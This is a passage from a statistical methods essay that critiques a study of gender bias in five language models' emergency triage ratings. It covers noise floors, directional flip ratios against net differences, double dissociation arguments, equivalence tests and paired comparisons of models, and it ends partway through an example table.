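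This test takes no account of direction. A vignette on which Gemini flips against the woman and Nemotron flips against the man still counts as flipped by both. To compare directions, Young and Matthews used an ordinary chi-square test on a different table, with a row for each model and columns for flips against women and flips against men. From the published rates and ratios, Gemini's row is about 629 and 469, and DeepSeek's is about 766 and 356. The share of flips that went against women is 57% for Gemini and 68% for DeepSeek, and the published chi-square for that difference is 27.9 (p < 0.001). Unlike McNemar's test, this one is unpaired. It treats the two models' flips as separate samples, although both models read the same vignettes. ("Testing whether two models differ in direction" takes up the consequences.)

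The researchers tested each of the ten pairs of the five models for a difference in flip rate and a difference in ratio, which made 20 tests. After a Bonferroni correction, seven of the ten differences in flip rate and six of the ten differences in ratio were significant.

### The argument for a dissociation

Young and Matthews conclude that "directional bias and overall sensitivity are dissociable properties". They draw this mainly from Nemotron and Mistral, which have the same ratio despite very different flip rates. Their results support a fuller version of the argument, which has five premises:

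1. Nemotron flips more often than Mistral (43.8% against 12.7%, p < 0.001).
2. Nemotron and Mistral do not detectably differ in ratio (0.92 for both, p = 0.97).
3. DeepSeek has a higher ratio than Gemini (2.15 against 1.34, p < 0.001).
4. DeepSeek and Gemini do not detectably differ in flip rate (12.0% against 11.7%, p = 0.58).
5. The flips come from the gender swap and not from run-to-run noise.

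Both pairs of models are needed because differences in a single trait, call it gender bias, could explain either pair alone. If the trait raised the flip rate a lot and the ratio only slightly, Nemotron could have much more of it than Mistral without a detectable difference in ratio. Gemini and DeepSeek count against this explanation, because their ratios differ clearly while their flip rates don't. That pair alone would fit a trait that mostly affects the ratio, but Nemotron and Mistral count against that.

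Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Researchers infer from these two kinds of patients that the areas work somewhat independently. Patients of only one kind would be weaker evidence, since they might simply have failed the harder task.

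Two premises are null results, which are the weak points of any dissociation. In *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite (2005) simulated patients who were equally impaired on two tasks. These patients very often met the usual criterion for a dissociation, an abnormal score on one task and a normal score on the other, even though they had none. Two scores just either side of the cut-off are enough to meet it. Crawford and Garthwaite therefore also require the gap between the two scores to be unusual in itself.

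The null result for Gemini and DeepSeek is reasonably well supported. The published figures imply that around 2,000 vignettes were flipped by only one of the two models, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about one point. Any true difference in flip rate is therefore small. A later section takes up the harder question of how much p = 0.97 can support for Nemotron and Mistral.

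The same data support a stronger argument that needs no null results. Schmidt and Biafora's short proof, reproduced in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, covers cases in which one measure rises while the other falls. Nemotron has a much higher flip rate than DeepSeek and a much lower ratio. If a single trait raised both measures, Nemotron would need more of it than DeepSeek to explain the flip rates and less of it to explain the ratios, which is a contradiction.

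This could still be explained by a single trait that raises the flip rate and lowers the ratio, such as run-to-run noise. If noise were the only difference, the model with fewer flips would have the more extreme ratio. But GPT-4.1-Nano has both a lower flip rate than DeepSeek (9.9% against 12.0%) and a lower ratio (1.11 against 2.15). Psychologists call this combination of results a reversed association. All four differences involved are significant after the Bonferroni correction, so the models must differ in at least two ways.

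The conclusion that these five models differ in two ways is modest. Chater warns in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can dissociate even if the mechanisms behind them overlap almost completely. The same applies to flips in the margin model, where the flip rate and the ratio both depend on the same shifts in log-odds. The five models could also differ only in how noisy they are and how strongly they lean. The results would then show that noise and lean are separate, which nobody doubts, but would leave open whether *sensitivity to gender* is separate from lean, which is why the fifth premise matters.

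### Repeat runs for one model only

Young and Matthews measured noise directly for Gemini. They sent it 500 vignettes twice with identical settings and got 499 usable pairs. The answers differed in two of those pairs, both times by one triage level. This gives a noise floor of 0.4%, with an interval from 0.05% to 1.4%. They took this as confirmation that the effects in the study reflect differences in the input. For the other four models, they decided in advance to count a flip rate below 5% as random variation.

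Floors in the sixteen-vignette comparison varied ninefold, so Gemini's floor is little help in interpreting the other four models' results. Bellibatlu and colleagues list EQUITRIAGE among the audits that did not measure a floor on the same decisions, cases and run. Even for Gemini, the repeat runs used OpenRouter, while the main experiment used Ollama Cloud. Young and Matthews acknowledge this and leave repeat runs on the original service, and on the other models, to future work.

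*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose answers were repeatable or not depending only on how the researchers served it. When the model handled eight streams of requests at once under ordinary settings, the full text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the final label varied on 5. When the researchers used calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 350 outputs matched the ones produced one at a time.

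The same work found drift that repeat runs close together can't detect. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer Google model, gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on any one day, but the label for one or two prompts changed from one day to the next, even though the model's name stayed the same. EQUITRIAGE took about 14 days to run. If a model received the two versions of a vignette on different days, similar drift would have added flips unrelated to gender.

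### The blind prompt as an accidental noise test

EQUITRIAGE may contain a much larger noise test than the planned one. The two versions of a pair differ only in gender, pronouns and name, and the blind prompt removes all three, along with age. Going by the published description, the two versions should be identical under the blind prompt, so any flip between them would be run-to-run noise.

The table gives the flip rate and the ratio for every model under each prompt.

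| Model | Baseline | Step-by-step | Fairness instruction | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%, 1.11 | 46.9%, 0.86 | 38.1%, 0.80 | 4.8%, 0.99 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%, 1.34 | 11.6%, 1.00 | 11.7%, 1.10 | 0.5%, 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, 2.15 | 57.5%, 1.35 | 11.3%, 2.12 | 11.9%, 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%, 0.92 | 46.9%, 1.04 | 34.3%, 1.05 | 13.5%, 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%, 0.92 | 63.9%, 0.90 | 48.9%, 0.96 | 63.5%, 0.99 |

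Young and Matthews treat blinding as a remedy and interpret the blind column as its effect. On their account, blinding nearly eliminated Gemini's sensitivity, halved GPT-4.1-Nano's, removed DeepSeek's directional bias without changing its flip rate, and made Mistral and Nemotron worse. They find Gemini's 0.5% indistinguishable from the noise floor, but they don't treat the other four rates as noise.

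It is hard to see what else those rates could be. A model can't be sensitive to a gender that appears in neither version. The ratios fit the noise explanation too, since all five intervals in the blind condition include 1, whereas three of the five at baseline did not. (Gemini's 1.22 looks like an exception, but it rests on fewer than 50 flips and its interval runs from 0.71 to 2.20.)

The software that removed the identifying details may have missed some, such as a gendered word in a free-text complaint, in which case the two versions would still differ. Nemotron's 63.5% is also surprisingly high for identical text at temperature 0. If the model had chosen at random among three equally likely levels for every patient, two runs would disagree about 67% of the time. Perhaps the service ignored the temperature setting, or something else changed between runs. According to the paper, the code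 for generating the vignettes will be released on publication. Comparing the blinded texts would then show whether they differ.

If the texts were identical, DeepSeek's results become easy to explain. The earlier formula for the flip rate has a version for any number of levels. Let pᵢ be the chance that the woman's version gets level i, and qᵢ the chance for the man's. The two ratings agree with probability Σpᵢqᵢ, and working through the same steps as before gives

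expected flip rate = average of the two floors + ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Suppose DeepSeek's floor is 11.9% and that, on every vignette, making the patient a woman moves 4.4 percentage points of probability from one urgency level to the next less urgent one.

A shift of that size matches DeepSeek's lean. Under the formula, it adds only 0.2 points to the flip rate, which brings the total to 12.1% and the ratio to about 2.1, almost exactly what the baseline prompt produced.

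DeepSeek's lean itself can't be noise, because noise alone would split its about 1,120 flips roughly evenly, and the actual split is 12 standard deviations from even.

The blind rates are only a rough guide to the noise at baseline, because removing the patient's age and other details changes how hard the decision is. On average, a model can't flip less often after a swap than it does on unchanged text. Nemotron flipped 43.8% of the time after a swap in the full vignettes, so its rate on unchanged full vignettes can't be much higher than that, yet its blind rate was 63.5%. The rate on unchanged full vignettes could still be anywhere below 43.8%.

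Premise five is therefore in doubt for the models that matter most. Nemotron may flip more often than Mistral because it is noisier, without being more sensitive to gender. Gemini and DeepSeek have similar flip rates, but the gender swap seems to cause most of Gemini's flips and may cause only a minority of DeepSeek's. If so, the two models differ in sensitivity to gender. The reversed association still holds for flip rates and ratios, but EQUITRIAGE does not establish that sensitivity to gender, with noise removed, varies independently of the lean.

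### Separating the name from the gender

Young and Matthews also tested Gemini and DeepSeek with three other edits to find out which part of the swap mattered. One changed the gender but kept the name, so that Keisha became a man called Keisha. Another replaced the name with one of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah. The third removed the name and gender but kept the age. They compared each model's answers with its answers to the unedited vignettes.

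| Edit | Gemini: flip rate, ratio | DeepSeek: flip rate, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender swapped | 11.7%, 1.34 | 12.0%, 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2%, 1.00 | 11.0%, 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 18.5%, 0.82 | 9.9%, 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0%, 0.95 | 12.9%, 1.25 |

DeepSeek's results are more useful. The same-gender name change works as a harmless edit, much like Yang and colleagues' paraphrases, and it changed 9.9% of the answers. So roughly four-fifths of DeepSeek's 12.0% flip rate would probably have appeared without a change of gender. This estimate doesn't depend on the blind prompt, and it supports the same conclusion. The direction of the flips does depend on gender, because the name change produced no lean, while changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57.

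Each of the smaller edits changed more of Gemini's answers than the full swap did. Young and Matthews suggest that a name matching the patient's gender stabilises the model's answer, and that the lean against women comes from the combination of name and gender. They describe this as the opposite of DeepSeek's mechanism.

A difference between the services that ran the model is at least as likely an explanation. The three extra edits ran on OpenRouter, while the original answers came from Ollama Cloud, and the reported number of outputs is too small to include a full new set of originals. Such a difference would add flips to all three edits, which would explain why their flip rates are nearly the same. It could also distort the ratios if the original patients included more women than men, or if the services differed in how urgently they rated patients of each gender. DeepSeek's edits all ran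 on one service, and its flip rates show no such jump.

The ratio in the last row of the table can't be compared with the 2.15 or the blind prompt's 1.00, because it measures something different. An ordinary swap compares a woman's version with a man's, but in this condition the researchers compared a patient of known gender with a patient of no stated gender. Young and Matthews compare the ratios anyway. They reason that age must account for part of the bias, because DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.25 when name and gender were removed, and to 1.00 when age was removed too. But if both versions in the blind condition were identical, the ratio there would be close to 1 whether or not age mattered. Comparing two blind versions that kept the patient's age would also have given a ratio near 1, for the same reason.

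### Prompts that multiplied the flips

Under the step-by-step prompt, flip rates rose to between 47% and 64% for every model except Gemini. The fairness instruction roughly tripled Mistral's rate and nearly quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's. Young and Matthews conclude that step-by-step reasoning increases sensitivity to gender, and suggest that fairness instructions may make a model's answers less stable by emphasising demographics.

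Noise could also explain much of this, especially where the model reasons at length. Without repeat runs under these prompts, nobody can tell how many of the extra flips are due to gender. The direction of the flips is again easier to interpret. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio with the fairness instruction was 0.80, with an interval of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise can't explain the lean against men that this prompt produced. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.35 with step-by-step reasoning, but a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller lean (see "What a ratio of flips hides when models are compared").

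Under the step-by-step prompt, Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, compared with 1.6% at baseline, and its agreement with the hospital's levels fell to almost nothing. Its steady flip rate of 11.6% is therefore not evidence of stability. Young and Matthews attribute the shift to level 1 to the model treating each risk factor it lists as a reason for more urgency. A fault in the software that reads the answers could produce the same pattern, for instance by recording the number of the first reasoning step as the urgency level.

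### What repeat runs would cost

Sending both versions of 500 pairs once more to each of the five models would measure the missing floors with 5,000 requests, a little over 1% of the number in the original study. For a model with a floor near 12%, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and recording the time of each request, so that an unannounced update to a hosted model can't affect one gender's vignettes more than the other's. They also advise repeating the measurement whenever the service may have changed.

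## What a ratio of flips hides when models are compared

A model's directional ratio, b/c, can move towards 1 just because the model has become noisier, even if women lose as many referrals as before. This makes the ratio a poor way to rank models by bias.

### How noise dilutes the ratio

Suppose noise causes r flips in each direction, and the swap causes s more flips, all against women. Then b is r + s and c is r, so

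ratio = (r + s)/r = 1 + s/r

The invented models P, Q and R all have s = 20 in every 1,000 pairs. Their values of r are 20, 50 and 200, so their ratios are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1. With no noise, 20 flips would go against women and none against men, and the ratio would be undefined.

The ratio depends on the flip rate wherever the flips come from. If F is the flip rate and D the net difference, then b/n is (F + D)/2 and c/n is (F − D)/2, so

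ratio = (F + D)/(F − D)

Raising F while D stays the same moves the ratio towards 1. The same relationship arises in planning drug trials. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test based on primary and surrogate* (2026) points out that the share of discordant pairs favouring a new treatment depends on both the treatment's effect and how common discordant pairs are.

Models differ enough in noise for this to matter. Suppose that describing the patient as a woman lowers the chance of a referral by 2 percentage points on every vignette. The ratio would be about 8.4 at the lowest instability floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured (2.5%) and about 1.2 at the highest (23.7%). Technical choices can change the ratio too. Majority voting cut Claude Haiku's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, which would raise the ratio from 1.6 to 2.2 if the 2-point effect stayed the same.

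Noise can also shrink the net difference, though usually much less than it shrinks the ratio. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* discusses trials that classify each patient as having responded to a treatment or not. Random misclassification makes the treatment look less effective, whether researchers measure the effect as a difference or a ratio. Suppose random errors reverse one in ten of P's answers. Its 40 flips against women and 20 against men become about 117 and 101. The net difference falls from 2.0 to 1.6 points, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.16.

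### Net differences in the triage study

Young and Matthews reported flip rates and ratios for the five models that rated emergency patients, but not net differences. Each net difference is the flip rate multiplied by the direction index, (ratio − 1)/(ratio + 1). For DeepSeek, this is 12.0 × 1.15/3.15, or 4.4 points. The table gives the net differences for all five models under the baseline prompt. A positive value means women got the less urgent level more often than men did. Because the published rates and ratios are rounded, the net differences could be off by about a tenth of a point.

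| Model | Against women, per 1,000 pairs | Against men, per 1,000 pairs | Ratio | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82 | 38 | 2.15 | +4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67 | 50 | 1.34 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 52 | 47 | 1.11 | +0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 61 | 66 | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 210 | 228 | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

Across the 9,346 pairs, Gemini gave the less urgent level to about 160 more women than men, and Nemotron gave it to about 170 more men than women. These net differences are almost the same size, even though Gemini's ratio of 1.34 looks much further from equal treatment than Nemotron's 0.92. Young and Matthews grouped Gemini with DeepSeek as directionally biased and called Nemotron's asymmetry weak. It is weak relative to Nemotron's total number of flips, but not in the number of patients affected.

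Nemotron and Mistral have the opposite relationship, with the same ratio but different net differences. Nemotron's is about 3.4 times as large because it flips about 3.4 times as often. Their matching ratios therefore don't show that they disadvantage men equally. ("Testing whether two models differ in direction" considers how much of the gap chance could explain.)

The comparison between Gemini and Nemotron also depends on which changes of level count. The net difference treats a move from level 4 to level 5 the same as a move from level 2 to level 3, although the second may matter far more to the patient. Gemini is the more biased of the two by another measure in the study, the gap between the shares of women and men placed at levels 1 or 2, which was 2.1 points for Gemini and 0.7 for Nemotron.

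The measures disagreed even more when the prompt changed. Step-by-step reasoning made DeepSeek's lean against women worse, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Its flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, so the net difference almost doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points. The gap at levels 1 and 2 tripled, from 2.4 to 7.5 points.

The instruction to ignore demographics gave GPT-4.1-Nano a lean against men about as large as DeepSeek's baseline lean against women. Its net difference went from +0.5 to −4.2 points, although its ratio went from 1.11 to 0.80, which seems mild compared with DeepSeek's 2.15.

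Even within one model, the ratio and the net difference can rank groups of patients differently. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.87 for patients under 45 and 1.97 for those aged 65 and over, so the bias against women looks slightly worse among older patients. But the flip rates were 13.5% and 10.2%, which makes the net differences 4.1 and 3.3 points, so younger women fared worse by that measure.

### When more cases can change in one direction

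A ratio of changes also depends on how many cases could have changed in each direction. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They gave three open-weight models short profiles of real people and asked whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on a credit card payment. They paired each profile with a copy that swapped the person's sex or race, and ran every pair twice, once with the model reasoning before it answered and once without. The models gave usable answers to 41,404 pairs.

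| | No flip with reasoning | Flip with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No flip without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 | 40,716 |
| **Flip without reasoning** | 620 | 68 | 688 |

Reasoning created 3,508 flips and resolved 620, a ratio of more than five to one that Pan and colleagues emphasise. The flip rate did rise, from 1.7% to 8.6%. But the ratio doesn't show that reasoning is better at creating flips than at resolving them, because few pairs had a flip to resolve. Reasoning resolved 90% of the flips in those 688 pairs and created flips in 9% of the other 40,716.

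In these pooled counts, whether a pair flipped without reasoning made little difference to whether it flipped with reasoning. With reasoning, the model flipped on 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed without it and on 9.9% of the pairs that hadn't. If flips with and without reasoning were unrelated, the same totals would give about 3,517 created flips and 629 resolved ones, almost exactly the actual numbers.

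Pan and colleagues ran a different check, which assumes that reasoning changes the answers to the two versions of a pair independently. For Qwen3-32B on the income question, reasoning changed about 7.7% of "no" answers to "yes" and 10.4% of "yes" answers to "no". A pair that starts with matching answers becomes a flip if exactly one of them changes. The probability of this is about 14% for the 3,720 pairs that started with two "no" answers and 19% for the 1,173 that started with two "yes" answers, so the expected number of new flips is 744. A flip is resolved if exactly one of its answers changes, which has a probability of about 16%, so the expected number of resolved flips among the 107 pairs that started as flips is 18.

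Independent changes would therefore create 41 times as many flips as they resolve, although a pair is about as likely to stop being a flip as to become one. In fact, 362 flips were created and 75 resolved, a much smaller ratio. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, independent changes would create more flips than they resolve, and by a larger ratio than actually occurred. The two versions share nearly all their text, so their answers tend to change together. Pan's group accordingly attributes the asymmetry to the starting answers and the rates at which they change.

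The same problem can affect b and c, because their ratio can differ between two models that respond to an edit in the same way. Suppose two models each reverse 5% of their referrals and 5% of their non-referrals when a researcher changes the man in a vignette to a woman. One model refers 500 of 1,000 men, so it loses 25 referrals and gains 25, a ratio of 1. The other refers 900 of 1,000 men, so it loses 45 referrals and gains 5, a ratio of 9.

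Here the net difference also changes, from zero to 4 points, and women do get fewer referrals than men from the second model. To separate a model's response to the edit from its starting answers, researchers can divide each count of flips by the number of cases that could have flipped that way. In the notation of the background section, these rates are b/(a + b), the share of referred men who lose the referral when described as women, and c/(c + d), the share of unreferred men who gain one. Both rates are 5% for both models. If the edit disturbs the answers, researchers can balance the effect by writing half of the original vignettes about women and half about men.

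Medical statisticians have long debated which cases to count. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which takes its title from a 1958 article by the physician and statistician Mindel Sheps, argues that the best relative measure depends on whether a treatment raises or lowers a risk. By that argument, the first rate is better if describing the patient as a woman only ever removes referrals, and the second is better if it only ever adds them. Under the paper's assumptions, the better rate should stay similar between groups that start with different referral rates. If the description removes some referrals and adds others, researchers need both rates.

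### Ratios based on different patients

Two models can also have different overall ratios because they flip on different kinds of patients. Suppose both have a ratio of 3 for chest pain and 1 for abdominal pain. One model has 40 chest-pain flips, split 30 to 10, and 100 abdominal flips, split evenly, so its overall ratio is 80/60, or 1.3. The other has 120 chest-pain flips, split 90 to 30, and 20 abdominal flips, split evenly, so its overall ratio is 100/40, or 2.5. The models lean equally for each complaint, but more of the second model's flips are on chest pain, where both lean.

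In the triage study, about 550 vignettes flipped with both Gemini and Nemotron. That is half of Gemini's flips but 13% of Nemotron's, so the two ratios describe largely different patients. The net difference avoids this problem because it divides by all the pairs, which are the same for both models.

Attempts to reduce bias can also change the mix of cases. The BBQ benchmark lets a model answer that it doesn't know, and one of its bias scores measures the lean among the remaining answers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out that changing a model also changes which questions it answers. The scores before and after may therefore cover different questions, and the lean can appear to shrink because the model has stopped answering the questions on which it leaned most.

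Comparing the models only on vignettes that both flipped would use the same cases for each, but those cases may be unusual. Comparing the models separately for each complaint keeps more of the data, as long as each complaint has enough flips.

### Ratios based on few flips

In the triage study, DeepSeek's chest-pain ratio of 9.1 comes from 91 flips against women and 10 against men. The answers clearly lean against women, but the ratio is an imprecise measure of how much. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 10 up or down by about three. The ratio would have been 13 with 7 flips against men, and 7 with 13 flips. The surplus of flips against women would barely have changed, from 84 to 78.

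The ratio also exaggerates how unusual chest pain was. The chest-pain ratio is more than four times the overall ratio, but the net difference is less extreme. Young and Matthews aimed for equal numbers of the eight kinds of complaint, which would mean about 1,170 chest-pain pairs. With that many pairs, the net difference for chest pain would be about 7 percentage points, or 1.6 times the overall 4.4.

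Small counts also push ratios upwards on average. If a model has ten flips and no lean, a 7–3 split gives a ratio of 2.3 and a 3–7 split gives 0.43, and these average 1.4 rather than 1. Over all possible splits, leaving out those with a zero in the denominator, the average ratio is about 1.29. With 100 flips it is about 1.02. A researcher who averages ratios over many small groups of patients could find a bias against women where none exists, and swapping b and c would turn it into a bias against men. The direction index averages zero for a model with no lean.

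In a follow-up to the reasoning study, Google's gemma-2-27B gained 58 flips with reasoning on the credit question and lost none. The ratio of 58 to 0 is undefined, so Pan and colleagues left it blank, as they did for a result of 2 to 0, which is far weaker evidence. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* describes the common practice of adding 0.5 to each count so that a similar measure, the odds ratio, can still be calculated. But the result then depends largely on the correction, since adding 0.5 to 58 and 0 gives a ratio of 117, while adding 1 gives 59. Medical researchers have the same problem when few patients fall into a category. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, warn that standard estimates can then be impossibly large.

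### Where the ratio is useful

The ratio does have an advantage over the net difference in that it doesn't grow merely because a model flips more often. If b and c both double, the net difference doubles and the ratio stays the same. The choice of vignettes can also change the net difference without changing the ratio. Adding 1,000 clear-cut cases that never flip to P's original 1,000 would halve its net difference, from 2 points to 1, but leave its ratio at 2.0.

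This matters when researchers want to generalise from a test. Young and Matthews deliberately included many severe cases, so 16.8% of their vignettes were at level 1, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's patients. DeepSeek's net difference of 4.4 points is therefore not a forecast of the difference in a real emergency department. The ratio might generalise better, but only if the noise and the lean within each kind of case stay about the same.

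The ratio describes the direction of changed decisions. In about 68% of DeepSeek's flips, the woman got the less urgent level. That figure would be useful to someone reviewing a sample of changed decisions, but a hospital choosing between models would also need to know how often such changes happen.

Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that two widely used sets of medical guidelines tell clinicians to combine a treatment's relative risk with the patient's own starting risk. A drug that halves a risk prevents 100 cases per thousand patients if the risk was 20%, but only one if it was 0.2%.

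Some bias scores already include how often the model errs. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is always correct. For these, the score multiplies the lean among the other answers by the model's error rate, because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. The net difference is calculated the same way, by multiplying the direction index by the flip rate. The two parts still need to be examined separately. The model UnifiedQA was equally accurate on the ambiguous questions about religion and nationality, but its errors followed stereotypes much more often for religion.

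A combined score can also hide large changes in individual answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared models before and after compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On some tests, between 13% and 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. Scores got worse by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

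Researchers should use the net difference to compare how many more women than men lose out. The direction index, or the ratio if there are many flips, shows how one-sided the changes are.

Researchers should always publish b, c and n, because all four measures can be calculated from them. For yes-or-no decisions they should also publish a and d, so readers can see how many cases could have changed in each direction. Separate counts for each complaint would let readers check whether two models' ratios differ only because the models' answers flip on different patients.

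## Testing whether two models differ in direction

Testing whether one model leans against women more than another requires comparing the two directly, using either the gap between their net differences or the ratio of their directional ratios. Researchers sometimes infer the answer from separate results for each model, which don't settle it, or use a test that ignores that both models were given the same vignettes.

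### Comparing two p-values

In the triage study, Nemotron and Mistral both have a directional ratio of 0.92. Nemotron's 95% interval (0.87 to 0.98) excludes 1, and Mistral's (0.82 to 1.03) doesn't. Someone who looked only at statistical significance would conclude that Nemotron leans against men and Mistral treats the genders alike, although the two estimates are identical. Nemotron's interval is narrower because it produced about 4,090 flips and Mistral only about 1,190. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio is

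√(1/b + 1/c)

which comes to 0.031 for Nemotron and 0.058 for Mistral.

Gelman and Stern (2006) pointed out this mistake in the title of their article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a 2005 blog post with nearly the same title, Gelman imagined two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the smaller one clearly isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

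Very different p-values can come from similar results. Gelman (2019) pointed out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If two experiments of the same size produced these results, the difference between the estimates would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

Some audits test such differences directly. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it away from others, and recorded which requests each model refused. When the user wanted to reduce another party's power, the odds of a refusal rose by a factor of 1.68 with each step from an individual to a group to a whole society (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). When the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, the factor was 1.62, which was not significant (p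 = 0.20). A direct test found no evidence that the two factors differ (ratio 1.08, interval 0.54 to 2.18), so these results don't show that the size of the other party matters only when that party loses something.

Young and Matthews sorted their five triage models into three groups, partly by whether each ratio's interval excluded 1. They put Gemini (1.34) in the group that leaned against women and GPT-4.1-Nano (1.11) in the group near parity. Their direct comparison of these two ratios gave p = 0.04, which is not significant after their correction for 20 tests, so the evidence for putting the two models in different groups is weak.

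### What a p-value of 0.97 can support

The argument for a dissociation relies mainly on the direct comparison of Nemotron's and Mistral's ratios, which gave p = 0.97. A high p-value shows only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. A confidence interval shows how large a difference the data allow.

*Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives the standard formula for comparing two ratios from independent samples. The 95% interval for the ratio of the ratios is

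(ratio₁ / ratio₂) × exp(±1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two logarithms. For Nemotron and Mistral, the ratio of the ratios is 1.00 and the combined standard error is √(0.031² + 0.058²) = 0.066. The interval runs from 0.88 to 1.14, so any true difference between the two ratios is probably modest.

The net differences are less alike. Nemotron's is −1.8 points and Mistral's is −0.5, a gap of −1.3 points. Adding the variances of the two net differences gives a standard error of 0.78 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.8 to +0.2 points. The two models may therefore lean equally, or Nemotron may put almost three more men per hundred at a disadvantage than Mistral does. (Both calculations ignore the shared vignettes.)

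Because their flip rates differ so much, these two models can match on both measures only if neither has any directional bias. A finding that two models have "the same directional bias" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result can mean that the difference is negligible or that the test was too small or too noisy to detect it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence tests to distinguish these cases. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still be negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that the difference is negligible.

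The usual way to test for equivalence is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the lower end of the margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper end. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin gives the same result.

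For Nemotron and Mistral, the 90% interval for the ratio of ratios is 0.90 to 1.11. The ratios would therefore count as equivalent with a margin of 0.8 to 1.25, but not with one of 0.95 to 1.05. The 90% interval for the gap in net differences runs from −2.6 points to just below zero, so the net differences would count as equivalent with a margin of 3 points, but not with one of 2. Even if the true net differences were identical, a study would need about 48,000 vignettes to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 1 point.

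The choice of margin can decide the result, so Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to set it in advance, based on the smallest effect they would care about. Young and Matthews set no margin for comparing models, and anyone who picks one now already knows which margins would let the models pass an equivalence test.

Recent papers on language models handle this in several ways. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), on whether compression harms a model, quotes a preregistered commitment that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points for 28 pairs of models, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *PRISM* (2026) labelled its analysis with a 7-point margin exploratory because a reviewer suggested that margin after the researchers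 had seen their main results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data would pass. That method would give 2.6 points for the net differences of Nemotron and Mistral.

Two results can also be significantly different and still equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on the same puzzles in English and Korean. The difference between languages was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. With enough vignettes, almost any two models will differ significantly in direction, so it is more useful to ask whether the difference is large enough to matter.

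### Keeping the vignettes paired

The unpaired chi-square test that Young and Matthews used to compare ratios does not account for vignettes that flipped with both models. Working back from the published McNemar result, as for Gemini and Nemotron earlier, shows that about 590 vignettes flipped with both Nemotron and Mistral. Each of these counts twice in the chi-square table.

If the two models usually flip against the same patient on those vignettes, an unlucky choice of vignettes pushes both ratios the same way, and the comparison is more precise than the unpaired test assumes. If they usually flip in opposite directions, it is less precise. The published figures don't show which is the case, but the margin of error on the gap in net differences would only fall from 1.5 points to 1.3 if all 590 flips went the same way, or rise to 1.7 if they all went opposite ways. The unpaired calculation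 is therefore good enough for this pair, but it can be badly wrong for models that flip on mostly the same cases, as two versions of one model might.

A paired test takes four steps:

1. For each model, score every vignette +1 if it flips against the woman, −1 if it flips against the man and 0 if it doesn't flip.
2. On each vignette, subtract the second model's score from the first model's, which gives a number from −2 to +2.
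3. Average these numbers over all the vignettes. The result is the gap between the two models' net differences.
4. Test whether the average differs from zero.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 pairs with these results.

| | B flips against the woman | B doesn't flip | B flips against the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flips against the woman** | 40 | 18 | 2 |
| **A doesn't flip** | 4 | 898 | 8 |
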